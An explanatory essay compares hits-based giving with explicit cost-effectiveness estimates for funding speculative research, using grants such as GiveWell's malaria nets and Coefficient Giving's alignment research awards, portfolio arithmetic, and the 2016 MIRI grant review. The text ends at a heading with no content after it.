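# Hits-based giving and explicit cost-effectiveness in funding speculative research

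## Two ways to decide which research to fund

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes will account for most of the good done. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the funder most closely associated with the idea. Other funders want an explicit estimate before they pay, meaning a written calculation of the good a grant should do per dollar, with a number for every assumption. Donors can use either method for any kind of giving, but both are harder to apply to research, because most projects change little, a few change a great deal, and nobody can survey the people a discovery will help before it is made.

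### A net campaign and a research group

Two grants from the summer of 2026 make the choice concrete. Coefficient Giving paid for most of one and all of the other.

The first way is to estimate cost-effectiveness explicitly, as GiveWell does. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the few with the strongest evidence behind them. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes its $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will supply 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 through 2029. GiveWell estimates that the nets will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted. Coefficient Giving contributed $212 million and GiveWell the remaining $64 million.

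The second grant went to Resolution, a new AI alignment research organization. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, and to check that they do. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company pays outsiders to do some of this work partly because the research has to keep pace as AI systems grow more capable and autonomous. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's award has a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution hopes either to speed up progress toward alignment that people can be confident in, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

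An explicit estimate suits the nets. The calculation goes from dollars to nets, then to nets in use (about 79% of them, in an older worked example from GiveWell), and then to the cases and deaths those nets prevent. For the Congo grant, GiveWell chose three parts of the calculation for deeper research: how well treated nets reduce malaria cases, how many children catch malaria and die of it in particular areas of the country, and how long a net keeps protecting. Researchers can measure all three, with some difficulty.

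Another link, counterfactual impact, is harder to measure. It is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. GiveWell thinks that 46 million of the 92 million nets would reach nobody without this grant, which implies that the other half would have arrived anyway. The grant therefore costs $3 per net but $6 per additional net. A donor who overlooked the distinction would think the grant buys twice as much protection as it does.

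The same chain of estimates is less certain for Resolution. It would need the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, the share of that probability that Resolution's research could remove, and the chance that another group would have found the same results in time. No survey provides any of these. A funder can still write down numbers, but each will be someone's opinion.

A hits-based funder starts with the people and the potential benefit. *Hits-Based Giving* describes how Coefficient Giving looks for strong track records, asks how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals and how much damage if it were badly misguided, and often defers to the staff who know a cause best. Such staff would have something to go on with Resolution. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists among the founders Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute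 and formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post to apply a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. They are betting that theory will help them tell which lines of automated research are promising. An outsider has little hope of judging whether they are right, but someone who has followed the field for years may well have an opinion worth acting on, and may be unable to turn it into a meaningful probability.

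### Expected value and the funding bar

Both methods weigh a likely good against a less likely but larger one by comparing expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000, which is also 500. A funder who reasons this way would see the two as equally promising, and would have no preference for safe or risky grants as such.

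The example assumes the 10% figure, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions err toward optimism more often than pessimism. It treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favor lower-risk grants, even when a riskier one looks better in theory.

Funders also need a funding bar, which is the lowest expected return per dollar at which they will make a grant. As of November 2025, GiveWell (2025) put its bar at 8 times the good done per dollar by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* puts the funder's bar at around 2,000 times the benefit of giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. The two bars use different benchmarks, so a bar of 2,000 is not 250 times stricter than a bar of 8. Both bars fall when a funder has more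 money to give away and rise when money is short relative to good opportunities.

A near-certain return of 3,000 clears the Coefficient Giving bar. So does a 10% chance of 30,000, because the expected return is the same.

Hits-based giving is a view about which projects to accept, and an explicit estimate is a way of comparing projects, so a funder can write an explicit estimate for a long shot. Coefficient Giving describes a team developing a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner does much good only if regulatory bodies validate its accuracy, national regulators use it in countries where lead paint is a serious problem, and those regulators then get the lead out of the market. Staff estimated the probability of each step, and multiplying their best guesses gave an expected cut of 0.16% in the world's total lead burden for $350,000. That is around 6,500 on the same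 scale, more than three times the bar.

The scanner was a gamble, and the estimate for it rests on guesses. But the last step of that estimate is a quantity researchers already have figures for, the harm that lead does to people now, and alignment research has no such endpoint. Long shots tend to have the least data, so funders who favor them usually rely on judgment, although favoring long shots doesn't logically require it.

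### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The two methods have a common origin in GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. Karnofsky later said at an event that they began with the problem of how someone should give away, say, $5,000 with only a few hours to think about it (GiveWell, 2018). Such a donor needs a recommendation and the evidence for it.

A few years later the founders met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who wanted to give away possibly billions of dollars within their lifetimes. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Donors on this scale could spend decades learning a subject, hire specialists and start new organizations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the partnership began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, which would look into any cause anywhere, while GiveWell kept recommending proven health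 charities. From 2013 GiveWell Labs was exploring scientific research and global catastrophic risks, and in 2014 it became the Open Philanthropy Project.

Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell on June 1, 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that the two groups used very different criteria and that their association had sometimes led people to misunderstand what kinds of grants Open Philanthropy was looking for. He also did not want Open Philanthropy's much more debatable work to damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and relatively uncontroversial. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company, which left its staff free to recommend investments and other spending that would have been awkward for a private foundation. It dropped "Project" from its name in 2019 and became Coefficient Giving on November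 18, 2025, as it began to work for more donors.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, has been the main source of the money throughout. Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, notes in an interview with Tuna that the foundation has no staff of its own. It works through Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By its own count, Coefficient Giving has directed over $8 billion since 2014, in more than 6,000 grants.

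The two organizations remained connected after they separated. According to GiveWell (2017, updated December 2025), Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have also helped pay GiveWell's running costs, up to a limit of 20%.

### What is in dispute

In the 2017 talk, Karnofsky called hits-based giving "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy. Outsiders have drawn the contrast more sharply. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, contrasts GiveWell's grants, whose expected value it calls relatively well known, with a framework in which 90% of grants have no impact.

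The two approaches differ less than they seem to. GiveWell wants the most lives saved or improved per dollar, and Coefficient Giving wants the most expected good per dollar. Neither prefers a small, certain benefit to a larger expected one, and neither thinks its numbers are precise. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. When two programs have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organization's track record.

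Funders disagree about whether to write down their estimates of how much good a grant will do. GiveWell treats the written calculation as the most important single input to a recommendation, partly because building it makes staff think through issues they might have skipped. The alternative is to rely on the judgment of an informed person, who may never state it as a number. That person is still estimating, because anyone who picks one research group over another has judged that a dollar does more good there. Writing the estimate down may expose a weak assumption, and errors are very hard to find in an unwritten estimate. But it may also lead the funder to ignore what the person knew and could not quantify. Coefficient Giving lists among the dangers of its own models that they can undervalue basic research and policy change.

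Outsiders can check an explicit model more easily than a specialist's judgment. GiveWell publishes its models for the charities it rates most highly, along with a tool that lets readers change the moral weights, such as how much averting a death counts against raising an income, and see whether the recommendation still holds. Karnofsky told the 2017 audience that taking big risks sometimes means doing bold things that are not easy to explain to others, and that having the whole organization vote on each one would be the worst way to go about it. If a grant rests on what one specialist has learned over years of conversations, a published write-up can convey some of the reasoning, but perhaps not enough to convince anybody. Outsiders can then trust the specialist, or wait and count the successes, as the forum post proposed. People disagree about whether a private donor owes outsiders anything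 more than this.

Coefficient Giving combines the two approaches. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that some causes, such as lead poisoning, have a natural metric, and that across its global health work it tries to translate different outcomes into comparable terms. For other causes, such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants "less illuminating". There it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons, and stack ranking, which means sorting proposals from best to worst without saying how good any of them is. Even in areas it can quantify, it draws on its program officers' judgment.

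Both approaches direct large sums. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would direct $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. Those recommendations rest on explicit cost-effectiveness estimates, while funding for alignment research depends much more on judgment.

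Coefficient Giving tries to spend so that the last dollar does about the same good wherever it goes, within causes and, according to its chief executive, sometimes across them. That comparison needs a common unit, which exists for the nets but not for Resolution, so no calculation can show how much money should move from one to the other. The funder therefore divides its money among several worldviews, sets of debatable beliefs about values, facts and method that each favor one kind of giving. *Worldview Diversification* explains that the division depends on how credible the funder finds each worldview, which is again a matter of judgment.

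## The case for funding projects that will probably fail

Karnofsky set out the argument for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. The essay opens by comparing a certainty of averting 500 deaths with a 10% chance of averting 5,000. Both options avert 500 deaths in expectation, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the gamble. Karnofsky's argument also depends on the claim that the best grants a philanthropist can find will often be gambles.

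### Why the best grants might be long shots

Karnofsky began with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on raising farm yields in poor countries, which many people now see as the catalyst for the Green Revolution, and he quotes Wikipedia's figure of over a billion people saved from starvation. According to the writer Jonathan Eig, the philanthropist and feminist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the combined contraceptive pill. In the United States, conservative donors spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and Steve Teles, who wrote a history of the movement, argues that they profoundly changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, without judging whether the effects were good. When Coefficient Giving restated the argument under its new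 name, it dropped the legal movement and added Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the March of Dimes charity funded despite scientists' skepticism.

The argument depends mostly on the size of such successes. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only one in a hundred of the billion lives, that is still 10 million. GiveWell estimates that its Congo nets avert a death for every $4,100, and at that rate averting 10 million deaths would cost $41 billion. The foundation could have funded a great many failed projects and still saved more lives per dollar than the nets do.

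But people remember the bold grants that worked and forget the ones that didn't, so a list of famous successes is a poor guide to the odds. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that survivorship bias is possible, but replies that the examples come from a small pool, because a list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in these issues, made before the gifts, would have been short and included these names. This partly answers the objection by limiting the number of donors, but a funder also needs to know how many projects those donors paid for and what they all cost. The issues also came to Karnofsky's attention because something big happened there. Other issues may have had equally prominent donors but no success on the scale of the Green Revolution.

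Karnofsky's next reason is comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. They can back an idea that will take decades to pay off, or one whose importance only a specialist would recognize. The economist Michael Kremer makes a more specific version of this argument for innovations in poor countries. In *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023), he suggests that commercial investors pass over projects with high social returns and low expected profits. This can happen when competitors can easily enter the market, when the main customer is a government strong enough to hold down the price, or when much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

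Karnofsky also expects the best opportunities to be neglected. If an idea has strong evidence, expert agreement and wide appeal, somebody has probably funded it already, so what remains will tend to look odd or unproven. The Congo nets don't fit this view well. The evidence for nets is about as good as evidence in philanthropy gets, yet GiveWell thinks that half of the Congo nets would have reached nobody without its grant. People too poor to buy a proven product can go without it for a long time. Karnofsky also warns that a funder who knows a field only superficially will drift toward projects that others turned down for good reasons.

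### The arithmetic of a portfolio

If a funder makes *n* grants with independent outcomes, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that every grant fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 grants, that chance is 88% if each has a 10% probability of success, but only 18% if each has a 1% probability.

| Chance that each grant succeeds | At least one success in 5 grants | In 20 grants | In 100 grants | Grants needed for a 95% chance |
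|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

The successes also have to be large enough to make up for the failures. If a grant has a 1% chance of working and does nothing otherwise, it meets the funding bar only if success would return at least 100 times the bar.

A donor who can afford five grants at 1% will therefore probably never see one succeed. The grants can still be worth making, because their expected value per dollar is the same whether the donor makes five or 300. If a thousand donors each made five, the world would get about 50 successes, and a donor who doesn't mind who does the good can think of the five grants as part of everybody's portfolio. But the small donor loses the chance to learn. Five failures are likely even for a good judge of 1% projects, so they barely distinguish that donor from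 one whose projects never had a chance.

Pooling money with other donors is one way around this, and there is some evidence from investing that it raises returns. AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, found that its investors' average annual return rose by 0.069 percentage points for each additional company they held. But AngelList sells funds that hold many companies, so it has an interest in the finding, and the investors who held more companies may have differed in other ways.

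Small portfolios tend to disappoint because returns on young companies roughly follow a power law, in which very large outcomes are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would allow. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits this curve to several large sets of investments and finds an exponent of 2.05. With that exponent, the chance of exceeding a given return falls about elevenfold when the return is ten times as large. Investments that return 100 to 1,000 times the money therefore contribute almost as much to the total as those that return 10 to 100 times, but hardly any small portfolio contains one of the larger ones. According to the paper, real returns have had a ceiling somewhere between 50 and 1,000 times the money over the past two decades, so the curve overstates how common the largest returns are.

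The table also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true within one research field. Suppose 20 groups all build on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being right. Each group has a 20% chance of success if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still two. But the chance of at least one success drops from 88% to 49%.

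Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, simulated how correlation between startups affects a portfolio of 40, each with a 4% chance of exceptional success. If the startups' outcomes were independent, the chance of no exceptional success was 19.6%. If they were all in one industry and tended to succeed or fail together, it was 32.4%. Spreading the money across five industries lowered it to 29.2%, but also accounting for shared locations and types of founder raised it to 32.5%. The expected number of successes was 1.6 in every case. The strength of the correlation came from models of bank loans, so the simulation shows how the effect works but not how large it is in practice.

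Correlation between projects leaves the average number of successes unchanged but makes several at once more likely. A funder who cares only about expected value can reasonably ignore it if each success adds as much good as the last. Ignoring it is a bad way to look for a vaccine, though, because the second success may add much less than the first, and a funder should then pay something extra for a more varied set of projects.

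### Counting the failures as well

Karnofsky's remaining reason is an analogy with venture capital, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, lose money on most of them and earn it back on a few. Philanthropists also divide a fixed sum among projects with very uncertain outcomes, and Karnofsky thinks the approach may suit them even better because they don't need a financial return.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares what investors put into American startups with what they got out, for startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% of the startups lost money. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all the money that came back. The researchers had to guess the value of many companies with no recorded sale price, but the result held across a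 wide range of guesses.

Inventions show a similar pattern. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities, and found that the top 10% in each set captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. They concluded that nobody should condemn a technology program for having many failures, but also that returns are so uneven that even a very large portfolio remains risky. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% earned more than 22% of the group's income, although an inventor's earnings may have little to do with how much good the invention does.

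When a few projects produce most of the returns, a funder has reason to expect most projects to disappoint and to judge the portfolio as a whole. But the case for long shots also requires a high average return. Lottery winnings go overwhelmingly to a few tickets, and tickets are still a bad buy because the average ticket wins less than it costs.

The best evidence on average returns comes from a public fund. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which began inside the American aid agency USAID, gave grants to people with new ideas for helping the poor, from road safety stickers to water treatment dispensers. Duflo and Kremer (2023) report that nine of the 41 innovations it backed in its first two years went on to reach more than a million people. Kremer and colleagues could put a dollar value on five of the nine. They then compared the benefits of those five with the cost of the entire portfolio,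 counting no benefits from the other 36, so survivorship bias can't inflate the result.

For example, DIV put $430,000 into a project to distribute cheap reading glasses, about 5% of what all funders spent on developing it. A trial had found that glasses made tea pickers 22% more productive, and the researchers assumed half that gain. The project distributed 6.8 million pairs, and DIV's 5% share of the net benefit came to $31.8 million. Together the five innovations produced $281 million in benefits by 2019. The whole portfolio cost $16 million, so it returned at least $17 for every dollar. The Global Innovation Fund, which makes similar investments, estimates in its *GIF Social Rate of Return* that five of its innovations returned $5 for every dollar it invested.

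The DIV figure is impressive but has two weaknesses. Kremer disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. And dividing the credit by each funder's share of the money doesn't measure counterfactual impact. If another donor would have paid DIV's 5% for the glasses, DIV's money made little difference to that project.

DIV's experience also counts against Karnofsky's claim that requiring strong evidence before funding would screen out the biggest successes. Kremer (2024), in *Economics and Innovation*, reports that 63% of the DIV innovations already tested in randomized trials reached more than a million people, against 12% of the others. The tested ideas may have been further along or had more capable teams, so the trials themselves may not explain the gap. Still, strong evidence didn't rule out hits here. DIV's grants were also much safer than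 the 1% gambles in the table, with about one in five reaching a million people, so its returns are weak evidence of what happens when nearly everything fails.

### What investors can see and donors can't

Venture investors put a little money into many companies, then put more into the ones that do well. Kerr and colleagues give an example of why this matters. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so its expected value is $100 and it isn't worth funding outright. But suppose a test comes out positive one time in ten, and a positive result raises the chance of success to 10%. The project is then worth $1,000 on average, which is $890 more than it costs. An investor who funds the project only after a positive result therefore gains $89 on average before paying for the test, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

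Donors can also fund projects in stages. DIV's former leaders now run it as a separate organization, the DIV Fund, which offers up to $200,000 for a pilot, $500,000 for a rigorous test and $1.5 million to expand what works, according to its *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*. But this approach depends on early results that give some indication of the final one. It works for reading glasses but less well for basic research, and in alignment research the final result may never be observable.

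The venture capital analogy is weakest when it comes to measuring results. A company is eventually sold, lists on a stock market or goes bankrupt, and the investor finds out what the stake was worth. A donor has to estimate the good a project did, and even DIV managed this for only five of its nine biggest successes. Investors who choose badly also lose their backers, while a foundation with one loyal donor can choose badly for decades. Karnofsky counts freedom from the profit motive as an advantage of philanthropy, and it is, but it also removes the signal that shows investors when they were wrong. Even with that signal, it is doubtful how well investors can pick winners in advance.

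### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

A 10% chance of success is an ordinary risk, but maximizing expected value sets no minimum on the probability of success. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

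Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless method always ranks some tiny chance of a large enough prize above a sure thing, however good the sure thing is. Under a timid method, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive method can rank A above B and B above C, yet not rank A above C. If a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, and a chain of improvements is always an improvement overall, then repeated swaps lead from the sure thing to a tiny chance of a huge prize, which must be ranked higher. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

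In Dyson's Wager, a thought experiment from Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one malaria death for certain by paying for bednets or fund speculative research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Maximizing expected value favors the research, even if that chance is one in 10^100.

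Most people take this conclusion as proof that something has gone wrong. Wilkinson accepts it and argues that the ways of avoiding it are worse. One is to say that extra good counts for less and less as the total approaches some limit. But then the value of a grant today depends on how much good the world already contains, so a donor would need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against the conclusion, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about ancient Egypt against two critics.

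Barrett objects in *In Defence of Moderation* that a consistent fanatic would spend all their time chasing minute differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be completely certain that an action won't produce it. The 2024 blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* makes a simpler argument in reply to Beckstead and Thomas, that people may do without formal decision theory when it gives absurd answers, as they did for most of history.

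Hits-based giving can be justified whether or not funders should ignore tiny probabilities. A funder could ignore every probability below one in a million and still make grants with a 1% or 0.1% chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas note that even timid views will tend to recommend some long shots. The question matters more for grants justified entirely by a minute change in the odds of humanity's survival, multiplied by an enormous number of future people.

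Even there, it makes sense to look at similar grants together before calling any one of them fanatical. Votes decide an election together, though a single vote almost never does. If a thousand grants each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will, which is worth paying for. If the whole field's chance of mattering is still minute, the donor really is facing Dyson's Wager. In practice, nobody can judge whether a grant's chance is one in a million or one in a billion, though the second makes the grant a thousand times less valuable.

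### The funder's own record

Coefficient Giving's restated case is a little more cautious than the 2016 essay, in which Karnofsky was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will do a disproportionate share of the good. It has also added its warning about optimistic estimates and a reminder that failed gambles can have real costs.

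Overestimating the chance of success distorts the expected return of long shots more than that of likely successes. A grant with a 10% chance of a return of 30,000 has an expected return of 3,000, which clears Coefficient Giving's bar of about 2,000. If the true chance is 5%, the expected return is only 1,500 and the grant falls below the bar. If staff think a grant is 95% likely to succeed and the true chance is 85%, its expected return is only about a tenth lower than they estimated.

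Coefficient Giving describes three of its successes as gambles at the time it funded them. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins when traditional funders were reluctant to keep paying for this work. The lab went on to build widely used design tools, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns to loosen the rules on building homes and has since won reforms in California and New York City. From 2016 it funded campaigns that pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 2,700 companies have made commitments, which Coefficient Giving says improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

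It admits disappointments too. Its money has advanced the science of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might be used against malarial mosquitoes, but the work hasn't yet saved any lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but Congress never authorized most of the proposed funding. Many of its science grants ended without materially advancing their fields, and some projects stalled or never finished.

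Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, and it gives neither the cost nor its original odds of success for any of them. Baker was already a leader in protein design, so that grant may have been less risky than it sounds, and a zoning reform does good only once somebody builds the homes. The cage-free campaigns look strongest, because few donors were funding that work and the companies' commitments are public. But Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of spectacular success, we would still expect about six such successes by now.

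## How a grant is decided on expert judgment

When a funder expects most of its grants to fail, a failure doesn't show that the decision was bad, so outsiders have to look at how the funder decided. A 2016 grant from Open Philanthropy is unusually easy to follow because the funder published a long account of its reasoning. It gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer science research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy published the account because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. It also reviewed the work more thoroughly than it would have for most grants of that size.

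### Choosing a field and a specialist

The process starts with choosing causes to focus on. Karnofsky described how this worked in Wiblin and Harris's interview *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018). Staff listed every global catastrophic risk they had heard of, from asteroids to pandemics, then read a couple of papers and spoke to a couple of experts about each. They rated causes on importance (how many people a success would help, and how much), neglectedness (how little others were already doing) and tractability (how realistic a success was). Choosing causes took about two years. Karnofsky thinks the choice may account for almost all the difference in how much good a funder does.

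AI risk looked neglected in 2016, when few people worked on it full-time. Besides the ratings, years of informal conversations with MIRI helped persuade Open Philanthropy's staff to look into AI risk. Open Philanthropy also chose which causes to expand into partly according to whether it could find the right person to lead them.

That person is usually a program officer, a specialist who investigates grants in one field. Karnofsky considers interviews very unreliable, so candidates did trial assignments. He wanted people who could explain their reasoning systematically, knew more than one way to make progress on their cause, and could get others in the field to be honest with them. The last quality is hard to find because nearly everyone who advises a funder may one day want its money.

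Karnofsky (2014) had earlier doubted that specialists were necessary. In *Expert Philanthropy vs. Broad Philanthropy*, he pointed out that grantees will always know more about their work than the funder does. He also suggested that if a tenth of grants do nine-tenths of the good, it may be better to look for outstanding people across many fields than to make fine distinctions within one. Open Philanthropy mostly hired specialists anyway, but left some areas to generalists who took the time to learn them.

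### From proposal to payment

Program officers hear about many projects from their contacts, and sometimes look for someone to fill a gap they have noticed. They can also invite applications through open calls. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research asked applicants for 300 words, promised a reply within two weeks, and aimed for a decision about two months after a full proposal. Open calls take staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post by staff at Coefficient Giving, the team closed one to put more effort into strategy and headhunting.

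Early on, the grant investigator writes a short note asking senior staff whether they are interested, so that no one works on a proposal that leadership would reject. The investigation that follows typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

The investigation of MIRI's grant took more work. Nick Beckstead, the main investigator, and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, asked MIRI for five recent papers or results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, except for one result that was still confidential and that only insiders saw. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. They found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, about what a bright graduate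 student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of its research.

An investigator also considers the best and worst plausible cases. Open Philanthropy uses the best case as a rough measure of importance, and the worst to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counterarguments. MIRI's best case was that a line of research few others were willing to fund would prove very important. The worst case mainly concerned MIRI's undiplomatic style, which staff thought had already made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem and might do so again.

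Open Philanthropy's staff rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but they didn't trust their own assessment enough to give nothing. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about AI alignment longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Staff also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and clearly, and to compensate it for the time it had spent on the review.

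The investigator makes the case for the grant to approvers in an internal write-up. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that by 2018 the write-up was supposed to cover what was special about the grant, how and when anyone would know whether it was going well, and the best case against it. It was also supposed to include predictions with probabilities. Approvers then question the investigator. They never required staff to explain all their thinking, and focused on the arguments that seemed most important or most doubtful.

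In 2016 both Karnofsky and Tuna had to sign off on a grant. Now a manager and senior leaders decide, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant in AI or biosecurity needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving then usually recommends the grant to a partner such as Good Ventures, which does legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve are funded, so in practice senior staff make the decision.

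The public heard about a grant only after this. Open Philanthropy had other staff turn the internal write-up into a public page, so that investigators could concentrate on choosing the best grant without worrying about defending it to outsiders. The page on the MIRI grant included the staff's reservations and a link to anonymous copies of most of the reviews.

### The rules Open Philanthropy rejected

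Karnofsky's 2016 essay lists principles that he considers sound for many decisions but wrong for hits-based giving. He judges a rule by whether it would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable, such as the Green Revolution.

| Rule | Why Karnofsky rejects it | What he offers in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Require strong evidence | Good evidence takes money and time, so well-supported ideas usually have funders already | Deep knowledge of the field, and a judgment of importance, neglectedness and tractability |
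| Seek a high chance of success | Nobody can justify high confidence without strong evidence | A best case big enough to pay for the failures |
| Defer to experts | Consensus attracts money, and changing experts' minds may itself be the hit | Staff learn the arguments, and worry if no experienced person agrees with them |
| Avoid controversy | Hits often change social norms that other people want to keep | Attention to possible harm, honesty, and no coercion |
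| Justify every grant in writing | Staff would avoid good grants that are hard to explain | A public account of the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process |
| Put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest | A specialist's friends may be the best advisers and grantees | Disclosure to decision-makers, and advice from people without such ties |

Karnofsky's test counts the hits a rule would prevent but not the bad grants. A rule that stopped one hit in ten and nine failures in ten would be well worth having, provided the funder had plenty of other proposals to spend the money on. He may still be right about each rule, but to tell, we would need to know roughly how many bad grants it screens out.

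Karnofsky illustrates the rule about writing with Open Philanthropy's work on macroeconomic policy, where staff formed their views over years of discussion with experts. He thinks other donors neglect the subject partly because it is so hard to explain. But a case can also be hard to explain because it is weak, and the approver has to judge which reason applies.

Conflicts of interest are a particular problem in a small field. Karnofsky lived with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of his colleagues had friends there too. If friends had been required to recuse themselves, he would have lost advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He accepted that these ties greatly raised the risk of bias, so he asked staff to disclose them to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, and understand the most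 important issues without relying on friends. In the MIRI review, staff asked for recent papers partly because Christiano, one of their advisers, might have collaborated on older ones.

The funder has since made this more formal. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. The disclosures are internal, which doesn't satisfy people who think a funder should answer to outsiders.

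Karnofsky also expected many outsiders to see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and underinformed, and he admitted that they would sometimes be right. He thought the funder could still avoid arrogance if staff stated their doubts openly, studied the arguments against their ideas, and followed ordinary ethics even when they were excited about a project.

### Projects, people and processes

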